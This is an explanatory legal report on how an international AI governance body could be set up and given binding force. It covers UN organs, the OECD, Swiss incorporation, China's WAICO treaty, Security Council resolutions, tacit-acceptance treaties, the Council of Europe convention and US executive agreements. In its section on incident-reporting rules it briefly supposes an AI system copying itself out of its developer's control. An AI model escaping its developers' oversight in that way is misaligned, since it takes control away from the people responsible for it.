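Under Article 22 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly can create whatever subsidiary organs it needs. The UN children's fund, UNICEF, began this way in 1946. The new organ does not need its own legal personality, because it acts through the UN's. UN staff work for it, the UN signs its contracts, and a 1946 convention on the UN's privileges protects its papers and people in most of the world, which gives it much better legal protection than the OSCE has.

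The Assembly used this power for AI in August 2025, when resolution 79/325 set the terms for two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They are to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and effects each year, without recommending particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups. The Assembly voted overwhelmingly to approve the panel in February 2026, over strong objections from the United States, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The Dialogue first met in July.

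No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so the United States could not stop the panel. But the Assembly's resolutions on how states should behave are recommendations, and it cannot give a subsidiary organ power over states that it lacks itself. The panel therefore cannot require anything of the United States, demand a company's test results or enter a data centre. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, concludes in a commentary on the International Law Blog that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation of AI, and adds that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty.

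The UN General Assembly set up a body in 2016 to investigate crimes in Syria, but it could not require Syria's government to cooperate. The government refused, so the investigators had to work from abroad until the government fell in 2024. The Security Council can do more because the UN Charter lets it bind states. In 1991 it passed a resolution that created a commission of weapons inspectors for Iraq and ordered Iraq to admit them. Any of the Council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, could veto a similar body for AI.

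The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries, is another possible parent. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020 as a political initiative, with a secretariat at the OECD and expert centres in Montreal and Paris. In 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's own work on AI. The partnership has thus been able to use the staff, accounts and immunities of an organisation with a treaty, while including countries such as India that are not OECD members. It publishes research and policy advice, and it has no inspectors. (The Financial Action Task Force also has its secretariat at the OECD, and the Basel Committee on banking uses the Bank for International Settlements in a similar way.)

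Setting up the body inside an existing organization is probably the quickest of the four routes, since the parent organization already has a payroll and immunities. But the parent's members control the budget and the mandate. The OECD normally decides by consensus, so a single member could block an AI body there.

### Incorporation under national law

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes technical standards, including some for managing AI systems, is an association under the Swiss Civil Code. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, and some are private, such as the American member, a non-profit organisation. Registering an association requires no negotiation between governments, and the association can employ people, own property and sign contracts like any other Swiss legal person. That status alone does not give ISO immunity from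 lawsuits or authority over governments, although a government can write an ISO standard into its own law.

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began in 2002 as a Swiss foundation, and governments, charities and companies sit on its board. It has since acquired much of the legal protection of a treaty organisation. Switzerland gave it immunities in a headquarters agreement in 2004, and the United States did so by executive order in 2006. Elsewhere, it has had to ask governments one by one to join a separate agreement on its immunities, and progress has been slow.

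The Fund can also inspect recipients without public authority. Its grant agreements, under which it pays out billions of dollars a year, give its inspector general access to recipients' books and sites. A recipient that refuses access can lose its funding. An AI body incorporated in the same way as the Fund could sign contracts with developers that give its testers access, perhaps in return for a certificate that customers or insurers want. It would have no power over a developer that declined to sign.

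### How much one host country can supply

Most of what a new body needs for its daily work could come from a single statute in the country that hosts it.

| What the body needs | What the host's law can supply | What lies beyond the host's law |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Capacity to employ, visas, tax exemption | Protection when staff travel |
| Money | Bank accounts, property | A duty on other states to contribute |
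| Contracts | Capacity to sign and to sue | Promises from other governments |
| Immunity from suit | Immunity in the host's courts | Lawsuits in other countries |
| Secrecy | Protection of files from search and seizure | Foreign court orders, and leaks by member governments |
| Inspections | Entry to sites in the host country | Entry anywhere else |

Courts abroad will often recognise a body as a legal person if its host state's law has made it one. In *Arab Monetary Fund v Hashim* (1991), the fund sued its former director general in London, alleging that he had embezzled its money. Arab states had created the fund by treaty, but Britain was not a party and English courts do not apply treaties directly. The House of Lords let the case go ahead because the United Arab Emirates, where the fund had its seat, had made it a legal person by decree. A body without any treaty could use the same argument.

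Immunity granted by one country does not apply in others, so each country has to grant its own. The United States does this through the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945. The president can designate an organisation by executive order if the country takes part in it under a treaty, or under an act of Congress that authorises participation or provides money for it. A line in a spending bill could therefore be enough, without a treaty. But the president can also revoke the designation, and the Supreme Court narrowed the protection in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019). It held that the act gives organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have today, which does not cover many commercial activities. An AI body that sold testing services to developers might have to defend itself in American courts.

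A headquarters agreement is safer than a statute because the host cannot simply repeal it. But if the body has international personality, the agreement is a treaty under international law, though only between the body and its host. Interpol and the Global Fund have no founding treaty but depend on such agreements. Governments that wanted to avoid even these would have to rely on a statute that the host's legislature could repeal.

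### The network of AI safety institutes

The closest existing starting point for an international AI body is the network of national AI safety institutes, the government teams that test advanced models. Ten governments and the European Union agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate on AI safety science, and the network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator.

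The network's main output is joint testing. In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had made public, and found that small differences in method could change the results. In a second exercise, members tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. In a third, in 2025, they tested AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. Members ran these exercises to learn how to test AI systems. The network does not pass or fail models, and its findings do not oblige any member to act.

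The network is a set of government offices that meet. It has no legal personality, so it cannot employ anyone, hold a budget or sign a contract with a developer. Companies give individual institutes access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024. An institute cannot freely pass on what it learns. American officials, for example, commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. To pool results on unreleased models, a joint body would need each developer's consent or new domestic laws.

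Chris Lehane's idea of building OpenAI's proposed governance body out of these institutes is therefore feasible if the body is only a secretariat. The OECD could host one, as it does for the Global Partnership, or the members could set up a foundation in a country willing to grant it immunities. Either could run a shared laboratory and publish common test methods, but the network's staff would still depend on the members' own laws for the power to stop a release or to examine a model in a country that had not agreed.

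### China's alternative has a treaty

China took the traditional route of a founding agreement for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it had proposed in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization". The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and a dozen Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them all). By November, China counted 38 founding members.

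Signing did not bring the organisation into existence because, as Magliveras explains, Article 15 requires three ratifications before the Agreement enters into force. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China was the first to ratify and described the organisation as still in preparation, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). On 18 November, Russia published a government resolution accepting the Agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification. No third state is publicly known to have followed, so the Agreement is probably not yet in force. Until then, the signatories have little more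 than a general duty not to defeat the Agreement's purpose.

Once in force, the Agreement will give WAICO a secretariat and a council of all its members. Members must pay annual contributions, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and can leave with a year's notice. Any state can join without conditions.

Magliveras suggests in passing that WAICO, if it succeeds, might go further and produce "hard law" on AI in the form of legally binding principles and guidelines, with "no need for a treaty". This is true of international organisations in general. If a founding treaty lets a council make binding decisions, the council can do so repeatedly without a new treaty. The decisions bind members because they consented to that power when they joined.

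That consent is hard to find in Magliveras's account of the Agreement, though. The Council is the "decision-making body", but every organisation has to decide on its budget, staff and programme, and those decisions need not control what members do at home. The functions in Article 3 are to align and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards, build consensus and share good practice. None of this amounts to a power to impose a testing rule on a member that opposes it.

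A court could not easily infer such a power either. International organisations do have implied powers, but only those they need for their functions, and WAICO can coordinate national rules without dictating them. The voting rules make the inference less likely still, because states rarely let a minority of members make law for the rest without stating it clearly. The Council is to seek consensus, and if that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. A quorum would be 20 of the 29 members, so 14 votes could carry a decision. (Magliveras says 13, which is just short of two thirds of 20.)

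Russia's procedure supports the same conclusion. A 1995 Russian statute requires parliament to ratify any treaty that makes an international organisation's decisions legally binding on Russia. The government accepted the WAICO Agreement by its own resolution, which suggests that it did not think the Council could bind the country.

A body with the powers Magliveras imagines would look more like the one that Jianyun Huang, a Chinese legal scholar, proposed in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), eight days after the signing. Huang's version of WAICO would set binding standards for high-risk AI, including safety tests, and monitor whether states complied. Huang thinks credible enforcement requires treaty authority, and suggests a framework convention to which states could add stricter protocols as they came to agree. WAICO's members could move toward this model by amending their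 Agreement or adding a protocol. Either would normally need the consent of each state it would bind, which means another treaty.

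## Can existing treaties be used to bind states to new AI rules?

Some existing treaties can bind states to new AI rules because they let an organisation's council, assembly or other organ make law for members that consented to this power when they joined. Lawyers call this delegated rule-making. The members of several older organisations granted this power, but WAICO's members do not seem to have granted it to its council.

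An organisation can make rules only on the subjects its members gave it. In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. The Court declined to answer in 1996, holding that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons but not with the legality of using them. A body for aviation or shipping would meet the same objection if it tried to regulate frontier models in general.

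To compare the mechanisms, suppose governments want a rule for reporting serious AI incidents, such as a system helping criminals shut down a power grid or copying itself out of its developer's control. A government would have to tell the others within 72 hours of learning that an AI system in its territory had caused serious harm or nearly done so. This rule is mild because it does not block a system's release or require governments to admit inspectors. An organ that cannot impose it is unlikely to be able to impose mandatory testing.

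### Security Council decisions

In Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, member states agree to "accept and carry out" the decisions of the Security Council. To use its strongest powers, which are in Chapter VII, the Council must first find under Article 39 that something threatens or has broken the peace, or that a state has committed aggression. It can then order measures short of armed force under Article 41. Nine of its 15 members must vote in favour, and any of the five permanent members can block the decision by voting against it.

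For decades the Council used these powers on particular countries and conflicts. Then, seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it passed resolution 1373, which ordered every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets, with no end date. A treaty on terrorist financing already existed, but only four states were parties to it (Musmeci 2023, *Taking Stock*). The Council imposed several of the treaty's obligations on all other states without first holding an open debate. The treaty now has 188 parties.

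The UN Security Council did something similar in April 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and smugglers. It declared the spread of these weapons a threat to the peace. A Chatham House briefing paper explains that this finding let the Council make binding rules under Chapter VII. *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires all states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against anyone outside government who makes or acquires such weapons. States must also control their borders, their exports and the materials involved. The Council set up a committee for two years to follow their progress and has renewed it ever since, most recently until 2032.

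These two resolutions are the nearest precedent for a worldwide AI law. With one vote, 15 governments obliged every country to legislate.

Many governments disliked that. Before the 2004 vote, India complained that the Council was assuming "new and wider powers of legislation", and Nepal called the draft "tantamount to a treaty by its fiat". The objectors argued that the Charter empowers the Council to deal with specific crises, and that governments wanting general rules can negotiate treaties, which each state is free to refuse. Defenders reply that Article 39 does not exclude general threats, and that Article 41 gives only examples of the measures the Council may take. Switzerland accepted such law-making only in exceptional circumstances and when the need is urgent. The vote was unanimous and included Pakistan, a Council member at the time, which had questioned the Council's right to legislate.

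Scholars have not settled the matter. Musmeci sides with those who would confine the Council to specific situations, but finds that governments welcomed four newer resolutions, passed between 2014 and 2019, on people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups. Musmeci considers this welcome relevant to how lawyers should now read Article 41. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, rejects the idea that the Council has a general power to legislate, but still regards the existing resolutions as binding. Wang thinks the Council has mostly held back since the reaction to resolution 1540.

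Musmeci observes that states are less willing to accept general laws from the Council on subjects other than terrorism. They would therefore be more likely to accept a resolution about terrorists who use AI to design a pathogen than one about companies losing control of their models.

Resolution 1540 may already cover the pathogen case. It requires states to control exports of "related materials", which it defines to include technology that is on national control lists and could be used to design a biological weapon. If a government put a sufficiently dangerous model on its list, the duty to control exports would arguably apply to that model. This reading is untested, and it would not address other risks.

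A broader AI resolution would need a finding that AI, or some use of it, threatens the peace. The Security Council has a lot of freedom in making such findings, and in 2014 it treated an Ebola epidemic as a threat to the peace. But the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* describes the implications of AI for Article 39 as "underdeveloped". So far the Council has mainly held debates on AI. In October 2024 it also issued a statement promising to consider scientific advances more systematically, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), but that statement does not bind states.

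The larger obstacle is the veto. At a Council debate on AI in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. An American veto of an incident-reporting duty is therefore likely, but it is not certain, because such a duty is much less than centralised control and the United States has since agreed to exchange warnings with China.

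If the United States and China did agree on a reporting duty, they could sign an agreement between themselves. The Security Council could extend the duty to the other 191 UN members through a resolution ordering governments to report, provided that nine Council members voted in favour and Britain, France and Russia did not veto it. Article 29 of the UN Charter would let the Council create a committee to receive the reports.

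The drafters of an AI resolution would have to choose their verbs carefully. In resolution 1540, the Security Council "decides" that states shall pass laws, but only "calls upon" them to send the committee a first report within six months. Most lawyers read "calls upon" as a request, so an AI resolution that copied the reporting paragraph would make reporting voluntary.

No state can opt out of a binding Security Council decision, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter the decision prevails over the state's other treaties. If a state disobeyed, the Council would need another vote to impose sanctions, and a permanent member could veto sanctions against itself or an ally. Permanent members can also veto a repeal, so a resolution is hard to end unless it has an expiry date, as resolution 2231 on Iran did.

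### OECD decisions

Article 5(a) of the OECD's 1960 convention also lets its council, on which every member sits, take decisions that bind all members. The council can make non-binding recommendations too, under Article 5(b), and the OECD's best-known work on AI, the 2019 AI Principles, is one of these. All 38 members, ten other countries and the EU have adopted the principles, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025).

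An OECD decision from 1981 on chemicals suggests what a binding version might do. Before it, a company that wanted to sell a new pesticide in several countries could have to repeat the same toxicity studies, often on animals, for each regulator. The decision on Mutual Acceptance of Data removed most of that duplication:

1. Experts from the member countries agree on a test method, for example for measuring whether a substance irritates the skin.
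2. A laboratory runs the test under common rules on record-keeping and quality control, known as Good Laboratory Practice.
3. The laboratory's own government inspects it to check that it follows those rules, as a further OECD decision of 1989 requires.
4. Regulators in the other countries must accept the data.

Regulators can still reject the chemical, and two governments can read the same study and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is safe enough to sell. This makes the system attractive for AI, because governments could share test results without first agreeing on how much risk is too much. A developer would have its model tested once, in an inspected laboratory, and could use the results in every participating country.

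The comparison has limits because a chemical is the same substance in every laboratory, while a developer can change an AI model every few weeks. Test methods for AI are also immature, as the national AI institutes found in their joint tests. And the 1981 decision requires governments to accept data but not to demand it, so a country with no testing law could join an AI version of it and still let companies release untested models.

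OECD decisions are also less binding than the words "binding on all the Members" in Article 5(a) suggest. Under Article 6, a single vote against blocks a decision. If a member abstains, the decision can still pass but does not apply to that member. Even a member that votes yes is not bound until it has completed its own constitutional procedures. An OECD decision therefore binds only the governments that agree to it, as a treaty does. Its practical advantage over a treaty is that the members already have a permanent forum, a staff and a standard procedure, and do not have to wait for a minimum number of ratifications.

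A reporting duty would suit the OECD fairly well. It already runs a public monitor of AI incidents, compiled from news reports, and in 2025 it published a common format for reporting them. An OECD decision could require governments to use the format and meet the 72-hour deadline. The Trump administration could abstain and let the others go ahead, which would be harder in a body that requires every member to sign. But the others would then exchange reports without the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

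China is also missing because it is not an OECD member, but it would not have to become one to take part. Since 1997 the OECD has let non-members join the chemicals system, and India, Brazil and South Africa are among those that have. A country that joins the OECD can leave on a year's notice.

### Rules that bind unless a state objects

The WHO, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) can bind a government to a new rule by treating its inaction as consent. An ordinary treaty binds only the governments that act to accept it.

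| Organisation and legal basis | When a new rule takes effect | How one state escapes |
|---|---|---|
| WHO: Articles 21 and 22 of its constitution | After a set notice period, for every member that has not rejected it | Rejects the rule, or enters a reservation, before the deadline |
| ICAO: Articles 37, 38 and 90 of the Chicago Convention | Three months after ICAO sends it to members, or later if ICAO's council so decides, unless a majority disapprove | Notifies ICAO of how its own rules differ |
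| IMO: Article VIII of the Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea | At least 18 months after members receive it, unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage, object | Objects before the deadline |

The WHO already runs a system much like the one in the example. Under Article 6 of its International Health Regulations, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be a health emergency of international concern. The Health Assembly, in which every WHO member has a vote, adopted the current regulations in 2005. They cover 196 countries, almost none of which had to ratify them.

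The regulations apply to disease regardless of its origin. If someone used an AI model to create a pathogen and it began to spread, the government concerned would already have to report the outbreak. The government would not have to report that a model could help create a pathogen, or that an AI system had crashed a power grid. The Assembly could not simply add such duties, because Article 21 limits its regulations to five health subjects, such as quarantine and the safety of medicines.

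The United States recently showed how easily a state can opt out. In June 2024 the Assembly amended the regulations by consensus. The changes, which the Biden administration had helped to negotiate, included a new level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". Members had until 19 July 2025 to reject them, and the Trump administration did so on 18 July, arguing that they would give the WHO influence over American health policy. The amendments took effect for most other countries in September. The United States remained under the older text until it left the WHO in January 2026.

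A reporting duty also works only if governments are willing to report bad news, which can reduce their trade and tourism. The WHO first learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health commission's website and from a disease-tracking service, and then had to ask China about them. Articles 9 and 10 of the regulations allow the WHO to use unofficial reports and ask the government to verify them, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. An AI version would need a similar clause, since a government might be just as reluctant to admit that its leading company had lost control of a model.

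ICAO's rules on aircraft safety, one of the models Altman named, are more flexible than people often suppose. Its council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote. Under Article 38, a state that finds the standard impracticable, or simply wants a different rule, must tell ICAO about the difference. Governments have filed thousands of these notices. Even so, a state has a strong reason to keep close to the standards. Article 33 obliges other countries to recognise its aircraft certificates and pilots' licences only if they meet the minimum, so an airline from a country with lax rules could find foreign airports closed to it. The legal duty is soft, but it has practical pressure behind it. (World Trade Organization rules also give some international standards extra weight, by a different route.)

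Lawyers usually mean the IMO's procedure when they refer to tacit acceptance. The maritime safety convention of 1960 required two thirds of the parties to actively accept an amendment. Members adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none took effect, mostly because governments did not get round to accepting them. Negotiators therefore made silence count as consent in the 1974 convention. The IMO adopted new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, and they were in force by July 2004.

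Tacit acceptance, which counts a state's silence as consent, helps only when states are indifferent, because a government that cares enough can fight a rule before the vote. In October 2025, IMO members were due to adopt a charge on ships' carbon emissions that would have taken effect this way. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. A rule on frontier AI models would affect at least as many American interests.

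ICAO and the IMO, the UN agencies for aviation and shipping, could adopt some AI rules, and both have China and the United States as members. They could require reports when an AI system causes an air accident or runs a ship aground, and governments already have to report serious air accidents whatever the cause. But an attack on a power grid, or an AI model that escapes its developer's control, would fall outside the agencies' founding treaties. Members would have to amend those treaties to cover such incidents, and most members would have to ratify the change. The two agencies are therefore mainly useful to AI negotiators as examples of how to write a new treaty.

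### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One existing treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is about AI in general. It opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe took part in the negotiations and may join the convention.

As of October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, according to a Dutch government record (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Israel, but not China, which did not take part in the negotiations. Only the EU had ratified the convention, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May.

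The convention is therefore not in force. Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, followed by a wait of three months or slightly longer (Council of Europe, 2024). If four more signatories, including three member states, ratified before the end of December 2026, the convention would take effect by 1 April 2027.

EU law makes the three ratifications harder to get. The European Commission thinks only the EU, and not its 27 member states, should become a party (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2025)265*, 2025). Unless that changes, the three ratifications have to come from the 15 signatories that belong to the Council of Europe but not to the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

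Once in force, the convention would be binding in international law, but its duties are light for frontier models. Parties must apply it to AI that public authorities use. For private companies, they must "address risks and impacts", and each party declares how it will do so. Hoxtell traces this compromise to the American negotiators, who said from the start that they could not accept binding rules on the private sector. The EU has declared that it will meet the obligation through its existing AI Act.

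The negotiators also left out national defence and allowed parties to exempt activities that protect national security. According to Hoxtell, American officials had wanted to cover national security, partly so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their national security activities. The EU and other states refused. The convention also excludes most research on systems not yet released.

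The one significant exception for research is Article 25(2), which requires parties to exchange "relevant and useful information" about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks that have arisen in research and in private companies. This is the closest the convention comes to the reporting duty in the example, and it could cover a model that a company has not released. But governments need to share information only "as appropriate", without a deadline, and could often invoke national security to withhold information about a cyberattack.

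The Conference of the Parties could recommend tightening the duty with a reporting form and a 72-hour deadline, but it could not impose them. Article 23 lets it discuss how the convention is working, recommend how to interpret and apply it, help settle disputes and consider amendments. An amendment would need the approval of the Committee of Ministers, which consists of the Council of Europe's own members, and then acceptance by every party, so any one party could block it. The preamble mentions that "further instruments" may supplement the convention, but a protocol with a binding deadline would be another treaty.

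The conference could still be a useful host for a wider AI body. It will have staff from the Council of Europe's secretariat and money from its parties, including those outside Europe. It could ask the Committee of Ministers to arrange outside expertise, perhaps from the national AI institutes, and publish common test methods as recommendations. None of that would require a new treaty.

Control over such a body would be contentious, though. Japan, Canada and the United States would have no vote in the Committee of Ministers. The European Commission wants the EU to have 27 votes in the conference, whose rules the parties have to agree on by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force. If the EU does not get those votes, the Commission would propose that EU member states join as well.

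China could join the convention only after it is in force, and only if every party agreed to invite it. That rules the convention out for OpenAI's May proposal, which had China as a member, but it suits Amodei's coalition of democracies much better. The United States would first have to ratify the convention, which the Biden administration signed, and President Trump has given no sign of wanting to. If the United States did ratify it, a later president could withdraw on little more than three months' notice.

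## Can domestic law and executive agreements do the work of a treaty?

A US president can bind the country internationally without the Senate's two-thirds vote, and presidents do this far more often than they send treaties to the Senate. Changing domestic law is harder, because a rule that stops an American company from releasing an untested model requires a statute, and a president cannot create one by signing an agreement with other governments. Countries could instead pass matching statutes, which would bind developers, but each legislature could later amend or repeal its own.

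### The American routes

| Route | Who approves it | Binding in international law? | Do US courts enforce it? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators present | Yes | Only if it is self-executing or a statute implements it | Usually by notice under its own terms, which presidents give without a Senate vote |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and a majority of both houses, before or after signature | Yes | Yes, as far as a statute carries it out | By notice to the other parties; the statute stays until Congress repeals it |
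| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Yes | Rarely, and mainly when it settles financial claims between countries | By notice from the same president or a later one |
| Political commitment | The president or an agency | No | No | At any time |

("Self-executing" means that the treaty takes effect as US law without a separate statute.)

Both kinds of executive agreement are also treaties under international law. If the United States breached a sole executive agreement on AI testing, the other country would therefore have the same legal claim as if the Senate had approved the agreement.

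*The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, a 2023 study by Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, shows how rarely presidents now submit treaties to the Senate. President Clinton's administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year and signed an average of 257 executive agreements a year. President Obama's administration sent about five treaties a year and signed an average of 148 executive agreements. When a congressional committee asked Obama's secretary of state, John Kerry, why the Iran nuclear deal had not gone to the Senate, he replied that "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

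Congress can authorise an executive agreement in advance, or approve it afterwards as it does with trade deals. A president can also rely on an older treaty that the Senate approved, if that treaty provides for further agreements. The State Department has cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as authority for agreements on assessing how well laboratories analyse chemical samples. An accreditation scheme for AI laboratories would look similar, but there is no such treaty for AI.

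The president's power to act alone is the most disputed. According to Bradley and colleagues, most commentators think it covers only matters that the Constitution already gives to the president, such as recognising foreign governments and settling claims. The executive branch takes a broader view. A Congressional Research Service note, *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), lists agreements for which the State Department cited only the president's constitutional authority. One of them established the Board of Peace, which President Trump launched in January 2026 and chairs. The department cited the power over the "conduct of foreign relations", which, according to the note, the Constitution does not expressly mention and the case law describes in little detail.

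The Board of Peace is a recent precedent for joining a new international body without a vote in Congress, though no court has endorsed it. A president could try the same route for an AI body whose membership duties the executive branch can carry out itself, such as sending experts to meetings or passing on warnings about incidents. Congress would still have to fund any contribution to the body's budget. But the president would need authority under domestic law to impose mandatory testing, because it would restrict private companies.

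### Why agencies prefer non-binding agreements

Political commitments avoid even these limits, since the executive branch claims it can make them on almost any subject. Until 2023 it didn't have to report them to Congress, so nobody had a full record of them.

Bradley and colleagues built two databases to fill the gap. The first holds more than 800 joint statements and communiqués from the White House and the State Department. The second holds more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements, such as memoranda of understanding, from 34 agencies. The researchers collected what was online, filed 23 freedom-of-information requests and sued the three least responsive departments: State, Defense and Homeland Security. They then searched and coded the texts, interviewed officials, and surveyed experts in more than a dozen other countries and the EU.

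Of the formal agreements examined, 57% contained commitments to regulatory cooperation and 53% contained commitments to exchange information. A fifth referred to inspections, usually considered a matter for treaties. The drafting was often careless. The State Department advises agencies to avoid "shall" in non-binding texts, but 45% of the formal agreements used it, including 31% of those that expressly disclaimed legal force. Such wording matters when a court has to work out what two governments intended.

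The number of non-binding agreements in the database rose over time, especially from the late 2000s, while binding executive agreements became less common. Officials gave practical reasons for this. An Environmental Protection Agency official said her agency often has no dedicated funding for a project and prefers not to be bound in case the money disappears. A Justice Department antitrust official called non-binding agreements "trust-building exercises" and said his division tends to use them with China, India and Russia.

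Officials still want binding agreements for some things. The Federal Aviation Administration requires one when money or staff change hands, so that it can recover its costs and protect its employees from liability. Another government lawyer described a binding umbrella agreement that covers matters such as liability and property rights, with non-binding annexes for particular projects. The AI institutes could use the same structure, with a short executive agreement to protect visiting testers and confidential data, and non-binding annexes to describe the tests. Officials could then revise the annexes every quarter without renegotiating the binding agreement.

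The databases are incomplete, so the trend is less certain than the totals suggest. The Defense Department alone had identified about 6,000 documents that might be relevant, but had handed over only several hundred when the study went to press. Older records are harder to find, which would exaggerate the rise. The researchers think the rise is real because nearly all the officials they interviewed reported one, as did all but one of their foreign respondents. They did not measure whether governments kept their promises, so their study shows that non-binding agreements are popular with officials, but not how well they work.

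### What the president has to tell Congress

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the State Department to send Congress the executive agreements that the Senate does not vote on. Congress amended the act in 2022 to also cover some non-binding agreements, and the new rules took effect in September 2023. The department must now send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the texts it has signed or finalised each month, with a detailed description of the legal authority for each text. It must publish most of them within 120 days after they take effect.

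A non-binding text falls under the act if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of either committee asks for it in writing. In April 2025, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee asked for the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people the United States had removed. The administration then included the diplomatic notes in its May report.

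The 2022 amendment would probably cover a memorandum that linked the American AI institute to its foreign counterparts in a new body. To decide whether a text is significant, the State Department considers whether it would require changes to US law, or create a new commitment or risk for the whole nation. A text on mandatory testing would do both. The department has already reported a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI.

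The act might not cover other AI deals. It exempts non-binding texts made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. It requires officials to write down binding oral agreements, but the Congressional Research Service finds no similar requirement for non-binding ones. Congress might therefore never receive a text of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen about humans and military AI. The September accord with AI companies also appears to be outside the act, which covers deals with foreign governments, international organisations and foreign entities, because the companies that signed are American.

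Compliance has been patchy. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, made seven recommendations, including that reports be more timely and complete. The publisher of *Lawfare*, a website on national security law, has sued the State Department for publishing texts late or not at all. On 31 August a federal judge let most of the case go ahead.

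The act gives Congress information but no veto. It matters for an AI agreement mainly because Congress now sees a binding text soon after signature, often before it enters into force. Congress could then pass a law to support the agreement, attach conditions or forbid the president to join.

### How an outside standard becomes American law

If an international AI body published a manual of tests for frontier models, the manual would have no legal force in the United States, even if the president endorsed it. Congress could give it force by copying it into a statute, by passing a statute that automatically adopts the current version, or by letting an agency adopt it.

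Copying means naming a particular edition of a standard in a statute or regulation. Federal agencies do this with thousands of private technical standards, and a later edition doesn't count until the agency approves it. Congress did something similar for the Kimberley Process, a non-binding scheme to stop trade in diamonds that finance wars. The Clean Diamond Trade Act of 2003 bars imports of rough diamonds that have not gone through the scheme, and it defines the scheme by a document from November 2002. This method is legally safe, but an AI test manual copied this way could be obsolete within months.

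With automatic updating, the law would require developers to follow the manual "as amended from time to time". American accounting rules work roughly like this. The Securities and Exchange Commission recognises the standards of a private board, and when the board changes a standard, listed companies have to follow it. But the commission supervises the board and can overrule it, while no American agency would have that power over an international body.

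Agency adoption avoids this difficulty because a national regulator decides whether to accept each new edition. US banking agencies, for example, turn the non-binding Basel accords on bank capital into regulations. The process is slow because an American agency normally has to publish a draft rule, consider comments and defend the result in court. The agency can still rely heavily on outside experts. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court let the US telecommunications regulator use a private company's financial projections because the regulator kept the final decision.

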